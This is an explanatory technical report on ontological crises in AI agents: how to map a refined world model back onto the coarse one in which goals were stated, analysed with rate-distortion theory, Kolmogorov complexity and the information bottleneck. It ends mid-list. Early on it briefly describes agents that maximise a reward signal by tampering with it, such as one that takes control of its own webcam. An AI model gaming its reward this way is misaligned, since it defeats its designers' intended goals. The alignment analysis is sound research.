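# Choosing a lossy map from a detailed world model to an older, coarser one: rate, distortion and who sets the measure

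## Why old concepts do not survive a better world model intact

An ontological crisis arises when an agent replaces the model of the world in which its designers stated its goals. In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions by predicting and ranking their outcomes, such as a person, a robot or a program. It makes predictions with a world model, which lists the states the world can be in and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It ranks outcomes with a utility function, which assigns every state on that list a number, higher for better. Because the function is defined only for states on the old list, an agent with a new list may predict far better and still have no way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

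De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, illustrates the problem with an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the designers can write the goal as a function of that movement. When the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model's states may not include them. The goal as written then no longer refers to anything in the agent's model, even though the region's temperature has not changed.

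When an agent's world model changes, the mildest failure is for the agent to stop working. In Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a household robot collects spare change using a world model of everyday objects, schoolbook physics and rudimentary psychology for people and pets. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function cannot process its new inputs, and the controlling program crashes. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an agent that fails but keeps running. The agent has unlimited computing power and is designed to maximise diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but it can consider only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. After it receives data from quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis still open to it is that a gigantic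 computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its actions would be hard to predict, but its goal would no longer concern the world its designers live in.

One could try to avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the signal on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, for which the signal is only a proxy, and an agent that maximises the signal may tamper with it. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds achieves it by taking control of its own webcam.

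People change their world models too, though it is unclear how much trouble this causes them. The wiki of the forum LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example of an ontological crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild crisis at most, because a world of self, other people and inanimate matter differs little from the same world with gods added, and both differ greatly from a world of particles. He thinks people mostly avoid the real crisis by keeping their everyday model and their values, and using physics formulas in the limited circumstances where they help. He doubts this would work in a future where minds are copied and merged, and he takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists.

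### A bridge from the new model to the old

Suppose that the agent, or its designer, does want to carry the goal across. Call the coarse world model in which the designer stated the utility function the old model, and the finer one that replaces it the new model. The agent has utilities for old states and needs them for new ones. De Blanc's proposal is to build a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to an old state, and then to look up the old utility there. Call such a map a bridge. The translated utility of a new state $x$ is

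$$U'(x) = U(\phi(x)).$$

The bridge runs backwards, from the better model to the worse one, because the utilities are at the old end. It can also be random. In that case it takes $x$ to a spread of probabilities $\phi(y \mid x)$ over old states $y$, and the translated utility is the average

$$U'(x) = \sum_y \phi(y \mid x)\, U(y).$$

For the temperature agent, a bridge would turn a quantum state into an arrangement of atoms, or a probability distribution over arrangements, and the old formula would compute a temperature from that. De Blanc expects that in practice a programmer would define the utility function once, on a model simple enough to understand, and have it translated automatically to a family of other models before switching the agent on.

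One reply to Dai's essay argues that, in a sense, a suitable translation already exists. A definite process leads from the world to a person's picture of it, and another leads from that picture to a judgement of value, so chaining the two gives a judgement about the world. A second reply argues that the requirements anyone can write down leave many translations possible, and that adding more requirements may never narrow them to one.

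Arbital's diamond agent shows where the slack lies. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can see that carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Is a diamond made of it a diamond? The old model had one kind of carbon, so the old utility function has no answer. A bridge gives one anyway: carbon-14 gets full value if $\phi$ sends it to "carbon" and none if $\phi$ sends it elsewhere. Arbital compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, once one knows that minds are made of parts and that chimpanzees have some of the parts and lack others. The choice of bridge is partly a choice of values, even where it looks like bookkeeping. (A bridge that isn't random also gives every new state in a group the same utility, so a smooth preference can come out as a staircase.)

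### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's finite state models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. On each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol with probabilities that depend only on the new state. For each action $x$, a model with $n$ states has an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each starting state. It also has a single output matrix $A$, with one row per sensor symbol and one column per state. The old model has matrices $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. Both have the same actions and sensor symbols, since only the agent's model has changed. A bridge is also a matrix, with one column for each new state and one row for each old one.

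He asks three things of $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same apart from the labels, $\phi$ should be the isomorphism that matches them up.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism.

The third is the one that matters in practice. De Blanc reasons that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and each other. An isomorphism can be undone, so he adds a second random map, from old states to new ones. He "fancifully" calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.

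A good pair of maps should let either model approximate the other's predictions. The matrix $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ translates a state of the new model into the old one with $\phi$, predicts the effect of action $x$ there, and translates the prediction back with $\phi^{-1}$. It should be close to $T_1^x$, the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged. Sensor predictions should also agree, so $A_0\phi$, the old model's sensor prediction for the translated state, should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $A_0$.

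To say how close, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution $q$ stands in for another distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, gives the usual interpretation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the extra bits needed to describe events that follow $p$ using a code designed for $q$. The divergence is never negative, is zero when the two distributions match, and generally changes if $p$ and $q$ are exchanged. If an event is certain under $p$ and has probability one half under $q$, the divergence is one bit; if its probability under $q$ is one quarter, the divergence is two bits. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the conventions for zeros. An outcome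 that $p$ rules out adds nothing, while an outcome that $p$ allows and $q$ rules out makes the divergence infinite. The discussion below relies heavily on the second convention.

For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

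The last two terms follow his prose because his printed formula cannot be right. It has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ there, but $A_0\phi$ has one row per sensor symbol, and $\phi^{-1}$ can only multiply a matrix with one row per old state.

In an early forum thread about the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many hard philosophical problems surround the choice of a world model. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. De Blanc treats each model's own matrices as the true distributions and the ones that pass through the bridge as approximations. This determines the order of the arguments but doesn't explain why he chose this divergence over another measure. The utility function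 $U$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the method returns the same bridge whatever the agent wants.

### Four places become five

De Blanc tries the method on a corridor. The agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four places and can step left or right; a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so old place 4 has utility 1 and the others 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. Intuitively, de Blanc says, it should still go to the right end. With some stretching one could argue for the place one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. (That place is three steps from the left end, just as the old goal was.)

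He searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score until none does. The search found several of these stopping points, called local optima, which may not be the best solutions overall. The bridge below is the best of ten runs, so a better one may exist. The last row applies the translated utility to the bridge shown.

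| | New place 1 (left end) | New place 2 | New place 3 (middle) | New place 4 | New place 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as intuition suggests. The sensor terms rule out the stretched answer. The agent sees neither end at new place 4, but it always sees the right end at old place 4. A map that sent new place 4 entirely to old place 4 would therefore give zero probability to what the agent sees, and the penalty for that is infinite.

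The infinite penalty is also why the middle place splits. Suppose the bridge sent it wholly to old place 2. In the new model, a step left from the middle leads to new place 2. The same step taken by the detour leads from old place 2 to old place 1, and from there back to the left end of the new corridor. The detour gives the true result probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. Sending the middle wholly to old place 3 fails in the same way for a step right. Both arguments assume that $\phi^{-1}$ takes the ends to the ends, as it does in de Blanc's result. If a share $p$ of the middle goes to old place 2 and the rest to old place 3, the penalties for the two steps contain the terms $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$ and $\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$, whose sum is smallest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

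The split is harmless for this goal because old places 2 and 3 both have zero utility. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2, the translated utility would have been 1 at new place 2 and about 0.5 in the middle of the corridor. Someone would then have to decide whether the designer meant the middle to have half the utility.

A better search could not have avoided the loss, because five distinct places cannot map one-to-one into four. The three inner places look alike to the sensor, but the agent can tell them apart by counting its steps to either end. Using random maps doesn't help. When each new place is sent through $\phi$ and back through $\phi^{-1}$, it has some chance of returning as itself. The return probabilities from each of the four old places sum to one, so the five chances of a correct return can add up to at most four. For de Blanc's maps they are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715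 and 1, or about 3.7 in all. The middle place is less likely to return as itself than as either new place 2 or new place 4, so de Blanc's description of the round trip as close to the identity does not fit it well.

A cruder pair of maps reaches the full four correct returns. It merges the middle place into old place 2, sends old place 2 back to new place 2, and matches the rest in order, so four places always return correctly and the middle one never does. This beats de Blanc's solution on the number of correct returns but is infinitely bad by his own measure. The best pair of maps for even this tiny corridor therefore depends on what one counts as damage, which the three desiderata don't specify.

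De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and admits that it is not computationally tractable for large models; he wanted only to open the question. His formula gives every state's column the same weight, however often the agent will be in that state, and this matters well beyond the corridor example. Because a single column's contribution can be infinite, a state that the agent will never visit can rule out a bridge that works well everywhere else. The weighting also depends on how finely a model divides the world. If the new model split the middle place into twenty states with different lighting, the formula would count that place twenty times. Other formalisms use probabilities. In Stuart Armstrong's generalised models, each model has a probability distribution over its situations. A relation between two models has to respect both distributions, so no set of situations in one may be more probable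 than the corresponding set in the other.

De Blanc's formula also doesn't penalize the size of the bridge, whether that means how much of the new state gets through it (which rate-distortion theory calls the rate) or how many bits it takes to write the bridge down. The formula scores only fidelity, so a bridge never scores worse for keeping more of the new state. This does no harm in the corridor, where the old model has just four states. But the temperature agent's old model has a state for every arrangement of atoms, and the formula rewards a bridge that reconstructs all of them, although the goal needs only a single number.

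## How rate-distortion theory states the choice of a bridge

De Blanc's formula leaves out how likely each state is and includes no penalty for the size of the bridge. Rate-distortion theory accounts for both. It is the mathematics of lossy compression, which shortens a message by giving up exact reproduction, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced it in 1948. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004) describes his problem as one in which a sender sees the outcome of a random event and wants to report it to a receiver. Both know the probabilities of the outcomes, but the sender may use only $R$ bits, which allows $2^R$ different messages. If there are more outcomes than messages, some outcomes have to share a message, and the receiver can't always tell which one occurred. They therefore look for the code that does the least harm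 on average.

The choice of a bridge has the same form. The random outcome is the state of the new model, written $X$, and the probabilities $p(x)$ of the new states are the source distribution. The states of the old model form what Shannon's theory calls the reproduction alphabet, the set of values that can stand in for the original. The bridge is the code, or the channel if it is random, and $\phi(z \mid x)$ is the probability that it takes new state $x$ to old state $z$. $Z$ denotes the resulting old state.

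The last ingredient is a distortion measure $d(x,z)$, a number of zero or more that says how bad it is to represent $x$ by $z$. The distortion of a bridge is the average

$$E[d(X,Z)] = \sum_x p(x) \sum_z \phi(z \mid x)\, d(x,z).$$

Shannon left the choice of $d$ to the user, and almost any $d$ is allowed. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that a sensible $d$ for sound compression puts only a light penalty on deleting frequencies that people can't hear. The measure needn't be symmetric either. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) apply the theory to animal perception, where mistaking a tiger for a bush is more harmful than mistaking a bush for a tiger, and mistaking a tiger for a lion may do very little harm.

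The probabilities fix two of the problems in de Blanc's formula. A state that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$, so it can't rule out a bridge. Dividing a place into many finer states no longer multiplies its weight, because those states share the place's original probability.

Random bridges also serve a different purpose in rate-distortion theory. De Blanc's bridge splits the middle place to avoid an infinite penalty. In Shannon's average, the distortion of a split is the average of the distortions of its two destinations, so it is never lower than that of the better destination. A random bridge can therefore improve only on size.

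Shannon's source is fixed, but an agent's actions affect which states it meets. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, find two approaches in research on decision-makers with limited capacity. Some studies fix the probabilities of the states, while others use the states that the agent's own policy visits, so the source shifts as the policy improves. The calculations below keep the source fixed.

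### How much of the state gets through

The entropy of the new state is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

The entropy $H(X)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the state $X$ is before anyone observes it. A state that is certain has entropy 0, and one that is equally likely to be any of four has entropy 2. Entropy is also close to the average length of the best lossless code. Grünwald and Vitányi state Shannon's theorem that reporting $X$ exactly takes at least $H(X)$ bits on average, and that some code needs at most one bit more.

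Seeing the old state $Z$ usually removes part of the uncertainty about $X$. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the values of $Z$. The mutual information is the part that has gone:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X).$$

This is the rate of the bridge, the number of bits about the new state that the map preserves. The second form is often easier to compute. If the bridge isn't random, $X$ determines $Z$, so $H(Z \mid X)$ is zero and the rate is the entropy of the old state.

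De Blanc didn't calculate the rate of his corridor bridge, but it can be calculated from his matrix once the places have probabilities. Suppose all five are equally likely, so that $H(X) = \log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. The two old ends then each have probability 0.2 and the two old inner places about 0.3 each, which makes $H(Z)$ about 1.97 bits. One time in five the agent is in the middle, and the bridge in effect picks one of the two inner places at random, with equal probability. This random choice accounts for 0.2 bits of $H(Z)$, which carry no information about where the agent is. Subtracting them gives a rate of about 1.77 bits, so about 0.55 of the original 2.32 bits are lost.

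The cruder bridge, which always sends the middle place to old place 2, has no coin flip and carries 1.92 bits, the most that any bridge from these five places into four can carry. The agent needs much less information for its goal than either bridge carries. It only has to know whether it is at the right end, which has probability one fifth, and that takes 0.72 bits.

Marzen and DeDeo studied organisms in environments with more and more states, a problem related to whether a richer new model calls for a higher rate. They assigned random penalties for confusing one state with another and computed the lowest rate for a given average penalty. When the organism could tolerate an average penalty above the smallest penalty for any confusion, the rate levelled off, because there were always more new states that it could safely treat as states it already knew. With exponentially distributed penalties,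 and the average penalty held to 1% of that from random guessing, 6.6 bits were enough for any number of states. When the tolerated average was below the smallest penalty, the rate grew with the logarithm of the number of states. So a bridge from particle physics need not have a vastly higher rate than one from classical physics, provided that most of the added distinctions are harmless by the chosen measure.

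### The trade-off curve

The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate at which a bridge can keep the average distortion to $D$ or less:

$$R(D) = \min_{\phi} I(X;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[d(X,Z)] \le D.$$

Shannon proved that this is also the number of bits per state that the best code needs for long sequences of independent states.

The curve never rises as $D$ grows, because a looser limit still allows every bridge that a tighter one did. At the right-hand end the rate is zero, and the bridge sends every new state to the single old state that gives the lowest average distortion. At the left-hand end, the bridge sends each new state to an old state that represents it best. If the old model can represent every new state without distortion, this end lies at $D = 0$, and the rate there is at most $H(X)$. If the old model is too coarse for that, some distortion is unavoidable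 and the curve starts further to the right.

Between its ends the curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. This is because, if a fair coin toss decides which of two bridges to use for each state, the mixture's distortion is the average of their distortions, and its rate is at most the average of their rates.

The corridor shows how much the sag can matter. Suppose somebody has confirmed that the goal is the right end of the new corridor, and let $d$ be 1 when a place goes to an old place with the wrong utility and 0 otherwise. (This assumes knowledge that the bridge is supposed to supply, but it makes the curve easy to compute.) Avoiding all error takes 0.72 bits. At a rate of zero, every place goes to an old place with no utility, and the average error is 0.2. Cutting that error in half, to 0.1, takes 0.25 bits, about a third of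 the full rate.

To choose a point on the curve, one can put a price on distortion and minimise

$$I(X;Z) + \beta\, E[d(X,Z)].$$

This expression is the Lagrangian of the problem, the standard way to replace a limit with a weighted penalty. The weight $\beta$ is the number of extra bits of rate worth accepting to reduce distortion by one unit, and where the curve is smooth, its slope at the chosen point is $-\beta$. The table gives the best corridor bridge for several values of $\beta$, using original calculations from the definitions above.

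| $\beta$ | Probability that the right end goes to old place 4 | Rate in bits | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.526 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.711 | 0.001 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.722 | 0 |

At $\beta = 3$ the translated utility of the right end is only about 0.51, but it is about 0.02 everywhere else, so the agent still goes to the right end. At $\beta = 2$ the translated utility is zero everywhere, so the agent no longer has a goal. Rate-distortion theory gives no reason to prefer $\beta = 3$ to $\beta = 2$.

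In biology, something outside the theory does set the trade-off between rate and distortion. Marzen and DeDeo write an organism's total loss as $D + R/\beta$, which is the earlier expression divided by $\beta$, and treat $\beta$ as a measure of how efficiently the organism processes information. Evolution can raise $\beta$ by finding machinery that needs fewer resources. An agent translating its goals has no such process, so someone has to choose $\beta$ or set a limit on the rate or the distortion directly.

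### Finding the best bridge

Once $p$, $d$ and $\beta$ are fixed, a standard procedure finds the bridge. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, name the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm as the classic solution and call it computationally feasible when the outputs are discrete, as the states of a finite old model are. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published it separately in 1972. It works with the bridge and with a running guess $r(z)$ at how often each old state gets used:

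1. Start with any guess that gives every old state some probability, such as equal shares.
2. For each new state, set $\phi(z \mid x)$ in proportion to $r(z)\, 2^{-\beta d(x,z)}$, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Old states that represent $x$ badly get small shares, and so do old states that the bridge rarely uses.
3. Replace the guess with the frequencies that this bridge produces, $r(z) = \sum_x p(x)\, \phi(z \mid x)$.
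4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the corridor at $\beta = 3$, an error multiplies a share by one eighth. Each old place starts with a share of one quarter, so in the first round the right end goes to old place 4 with probability 0.73. The bridge then uses old place 4 less than a quarter of the time, which lowers that place's share in the next round. The probability falls to 0.63, 0.58 and 0.55, and settles at 0.508.

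Neither step can increase the Lagrangian, and because the Lagrangian is convex, the procedure can't get stuck at a poor local optimum as de Blanc's hill-climbing could. The guarantee holds only if $d$ is a fixed table of numbers. His penalties aren't fixed, because the penalty for a state depends on the rest of the bridge and on the map back.

### Two senses of a small map

A bridge with a low rate can still need a very long description. Suppose the new model has $2^{20}$ equally likely states, about a million. If the old model has just as many, the identity map sends each new state to its counterpart. Its rate is 20 bits, the highest possible, but "leave the state as it is" describes it completely. Suppose instead that a coin flip for each new state permanently assigns it to one of two old states. This bridge has a rate of at most 1 bit, but writing it down takes about $2^{20}$ bits, because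 one has to list the result of every flip.

Clever notation would rarely shorten a list of coin flips, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Grünwald and Vitányi give a bound showing that at most about one list in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. They also point out that a source that sends only one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complicated each message is.

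The description length of a bridge, written $K(\phi)$, is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes $K(\phi)$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For small bridges, that constant could be larger than the differences between candidates, so all candidates have to be compared in the same language. No program can compute $K$ in general, but the length of any program that computes a bridge is an upper limit on that bridge's $K$.

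Kolmogorov also proposed a lossy version in 1974. His structure function, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2002), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, analyse in detail, concerns a single string of data $x$ and involves no probabilities. A description of $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that contains it, and a program of at most $k$ bits has to be able to list the set. Given $S$, picking out $x$ takes another $\log_2 |S|$ bits, and these serve as the distortion:

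$$h_x(k) = \min \{ \log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le k \}.$$

Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender reports that the picture shows rain, and the receiver draws the individual drops at random.

In their paper on individual data, Vereshchagin and Vitányi allow other distortion measures and ask for the shortest description $y$ with $d(x,y)$ at most $D$. The paper isn't about bridges, but the definition carries over if the thing to describe is the new model with its probabilities, and the description is the bridge. The problem is then to find

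$$L(D) = \min_{\phi} \{ K(\phi) : E[d(X,Z)] \le D \}.$$

Description length is a better measure of a bridge's size than the rate when the bridge is chosen only once. The rate measures the bits needed for each state, which suits an organism that has to perceive and remember its surroundings from moment to moment. An agent in an ontological crisis picks one bridge and applies it to every state, so somebody has to specify, learn or check the map itself. Kolmogorov similarly found the probabilistic definition of information convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but didn't see how to apply it to a novel.

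A natural concept and an arbitrary one can also have the same rate. "Warmer than 20 degrees" and a labelling by coin flips can both carry exactly one bit, and only description length gives a reason to prefer the first. A designer who wrote a goal about temperature presumably didn't mean the coin-flip labelling.

Much of the convenient mathematics is lost when $K$ measures the rate. For individual strings, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curve can take almost any downward shape, including long flat stretches and sudden drops. In one of their examples, where $d$ is the share of wrong bits, raising the allowed distortion from one sixth to one third barely lowers the rate. The curves averaged over the strings from a random source come close to Shannon's under suitable conditions, including some on the distortion measure that one would have to check for bridges. No counterpart to the Blahut-Arimoto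 algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest bridge, because that would require computing $K$.

Approximations can still work well. Vereshchagin and Vitányi report an experiment on a simple image of a cross with added noise, which used a specially written compression program, similar to common ones such as bzip2, in place of Kolmogorov complexity. At about 250 bits, the best description of the noisy image was the clean cross with three bits wrong. At about 3,100 bits, it also reproduced the noise. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, used standard compression techniques on several kinds of objects and got good results, but the search problem was difficult and they describe their solutions as not time efficient. They value the approach because classical theory needs a source distribution that is hard to know. A bridge still needs a distribution,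 because $L(D)$ averages distortion over the new states.

### The same four concepts, used differently

A constructed example shows that neither sense of size determines what the bridge should keep. An agent looks after a greenhouse. Each state in its new model specifies one of four equally likely types of weather and whether there is a leak, so the new model has eight states. The old model has four. A leak has a 1% probability in any weather and lowers utility by 100 units, while the weather does not affect utility. The weather contributes 2 bits of entropy and the leak 0.081, for a total of 2.081 bits.

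The table compares three deterministic bridges. The information lost is $H(X \mid Z)$. The utility error is the average squared difference between a new state's utility and that of the old state that represents it. Each old state has the average utility of the new states that the bridge sends to it, because that minimizes the error. The example and its calculations are original to this report.

| Bridge | Old states used | Rate in bits | Information lost in bits | Mean squared utility error |
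|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 4 | 2.000 | 0.081 | 99 |
| Leak only | 2 | 0.081 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Mixed: leak; no leak and type 1; no leak and type 2; no leak and type 3 or 4 | 4 | 1.566 | 0.515 | 0 |

Under the weather bridge, every old state has a utility of −1, the average loss from leaks, so the agent would not distinguish a leaking greenhouse from a sound one. It is off by 1 unit when there is no leak and by 99 when there is one, for a mean squared error of 99.

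The rate and the information lost add up to 2.081 in every row because the rate is defined as the entropy minus the information lost. Grünwald and Vitányi show that if distortion is the information lost about the state, then $R(D) = H(X) - D$, which is a straight line. Because the line is straight, the best bridge under the Lagrangian keeps as much information as the old model can hold when $\beta$ is above 1, and none when $\beta$ is below 1. A bridge into four states can keep at most 2 bits. The weather bridge keeps 2 bits, so by this measure no other bridge into four states is better.

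By utility error it is the worst of the three. The leak accounts for about 4% of the entropy and all of the differences in utility, so a bridge can drop it and still look almost perfect when measured by entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi notice a similar problem with numerical measurements. If distortion is the number of missing bits, a missing last digit counts as much as a missing first one, although the first digits carry most of the meaning.

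All three bridges take only a line or two to write down, so a preference for small bridges doesn't decide between them. A limit on the rate could exclude the weather bridge, but a limit of 1 bit would also exclude the mixed one, and neither limit has anything to do with leaks. With four old states available and the same probabilities for the new ones, someone who measures distortion by lost information will choose the weather bridge, while someone who measures it by utility error will choose one of the other two.

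## First view: measure distortion by the predictions that are lost

The measure that favours the weather bridge has advantages, even though that bridge is a poor choice for an agent that has to deal with leaks. Predictive distortion is the information about later events that a bridge loses. An agent can calculate it from the two models and the probabilities of the new states, without anyone having to say what is valuable. This is convenient in an ontological crisis, when it is unclear how to translate the agent's values. De Blanc's formula is an early measure of this kind, although it gives every state the same weight.

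The measure also looks safe when a bridge preserves every prediction. Whatever a designer cares about presumably affects what happens in the world, so such a bridge should preserve that too, even if nobody can say what it is. But a bridge into a coarser model nearly always loses some predictions, so the case for the measure depends on whether small losses of predictive information lead only to small losses of value.

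### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that an arbitrary distortion measure amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound, so a code that keeps only the words can be very short. It suits a system that recognises speech, but it is useless for recognising the speaker. Their proposal is to name a second variable $Y$ that settles what is relevant, and then to find the bridge that minimises

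$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the rate. $I(Z;Y)$ is the information that the old state gives about $Y$, and $\beta$ is the number of bits of rate we would accept to gain one bit of that information. In the predictive view, $Y$ is the future, either the new model's later states or later sensor readings.

The formula doesn't mention a distortion measure, but it implies one. The bridge looks only at $X$, so $Z$ can't hold any information about $Y$ that $X$ lacks. The information lost is

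$$\Delta I = I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y) = \sum_{x,z} p(x)\,\phi(z \mid x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z)\big).$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the new model's forecast of $Y$ from state $x$, and $p(\cdot \mid z)$ is the best forecast for someone who knows only $z$. Since $I(X;Y)$ is the same for every bridge, minimising the formula of Tishby and colleagues is equivalent to minimising $I(X;Z) + \beta\,\Delta I$. This is the Lagrangian of rate-distortion theory, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts as $d(x,z)$. Tishby and colleagues stress that they derived the divergence from the problem rather than assuming it, which is a better reason for using it than de Blanc gave.

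Unlike in ordinary rate-distortion theory, the distortion measure here changes with the bridge, because the forecast $p(\cdot \mid z)$ averages the forecasts of all the new states that the bridge sends to $z$. The algorithm therefore needs an extra step in each round to recompute the forecast for each $z$, and it can stop at a local optimum.

For an agent with a goal to translate, a worse problem is that the information bottleneck does not account for what the old states mean. If we exchange old places 1 and 4 in any bridge for the corridor, the rate and the predictive information stay the same, but the agent now walks to the wrong end. The bottleneck also does not penalise merging distant places more than merging nearby ones. Suppose the agent looks around, steps left and looks, then takes two steps right and looks again. The five new places produce five different sequences of readings.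 If the places are equally likely, merging any two loses 0.4 bits of predictive information, so merging the two ends loses no more than merging the middle place with its neighbour.

One can repair this by holding the old states to their old forecasts. Let $q(\cdot \mid z)$ be the old model's own forecast from state $z$, and set

$$d(x,z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid z)\big).$$

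This distortion is a fixed table of numbers, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm again finds the best bridge. Its average is never less than $\Delta I$, so limiting it also limits the information lost. In the corridor, new places 1, 2, 4 and 5 produce exactly the readings that the old model predicts for its places 1 to 4, so each maps to its match with no distortion. An agent that starts at the middle place sees neither end on any of its three looks. The old model rules this out from every starting place, so the divergence is infinite for any bridge. If each reading has a small chance of being wrong, the divergence becomes finite, and old places 2 and 3 tie as the best choice because each gets one of the three readings wrong, while the old ends get two wrong. De Blanc's search found nearly the same tie, splitting the middle place almost evenly between old places 2 and 3.

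### Merging states that have the same future

Some pasts can be merged without losing any predictions. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) studies sequences of measurements, with the past as $X$ and the future as $Y$. It puts two pasts in the same group, called a causal state, if both give the same probabilities for the entire future. The causal states keep all the predictive information, and no other grouping that does so has a lower entropy. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) had already explained how causal states relate to the information bottleneck. *Optimal Causal Inference* proves that the bottleneck finds exactly the causal states as the penalty on size shrinks towards zero. The penalty can't be zero, because needlessly fine groupings would then score just as well.

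The same rule applies to the states of a new model. In the greenhouse, suppose that a leak lasts until tomorrow but the weather changes at random every day. Today's weather then predicts nothing, and the eight new states fall into two causal states, leak and no leak. The bridge that keeps only the leak therefore loses no predictions. Measuring lost predictions is better here than measuring the information lost about the current state, because the latter favours the weather bridge however the weather behaves.

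If the weather also lasts until tomorrow, all eight states have different futures. Each bridge then loses as much about tomorrow as about today, so the weather bridge again comes out best. In intermediate cases, today's weather carries over with some probability, and tomorrow's weather is otherwise a random draw from the four types. The weather bridge overtakes the mixed one once that probability passes about 38%. Predictive distortion therefore distinguishes the weather from noise, but it doesn't account for the weather being worthless.

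When a bridge has to merge states with different futures, the cost depends on the process. Still and colleagues computed the trade-off for several artificial sequences, using the last three symbols to predict the next two:

- In the first sequence a 1 always follows a 0, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. The last three symbols have about 2.25 bits of entropy, but two states carrying 0.92 bits keep everything that helps to predict.
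- A sequence that repeats 0011 forever has four causal states. Two states can capture only half of the 2 bits of predictive information, so each bit of size saved costs a full bit of prediction.
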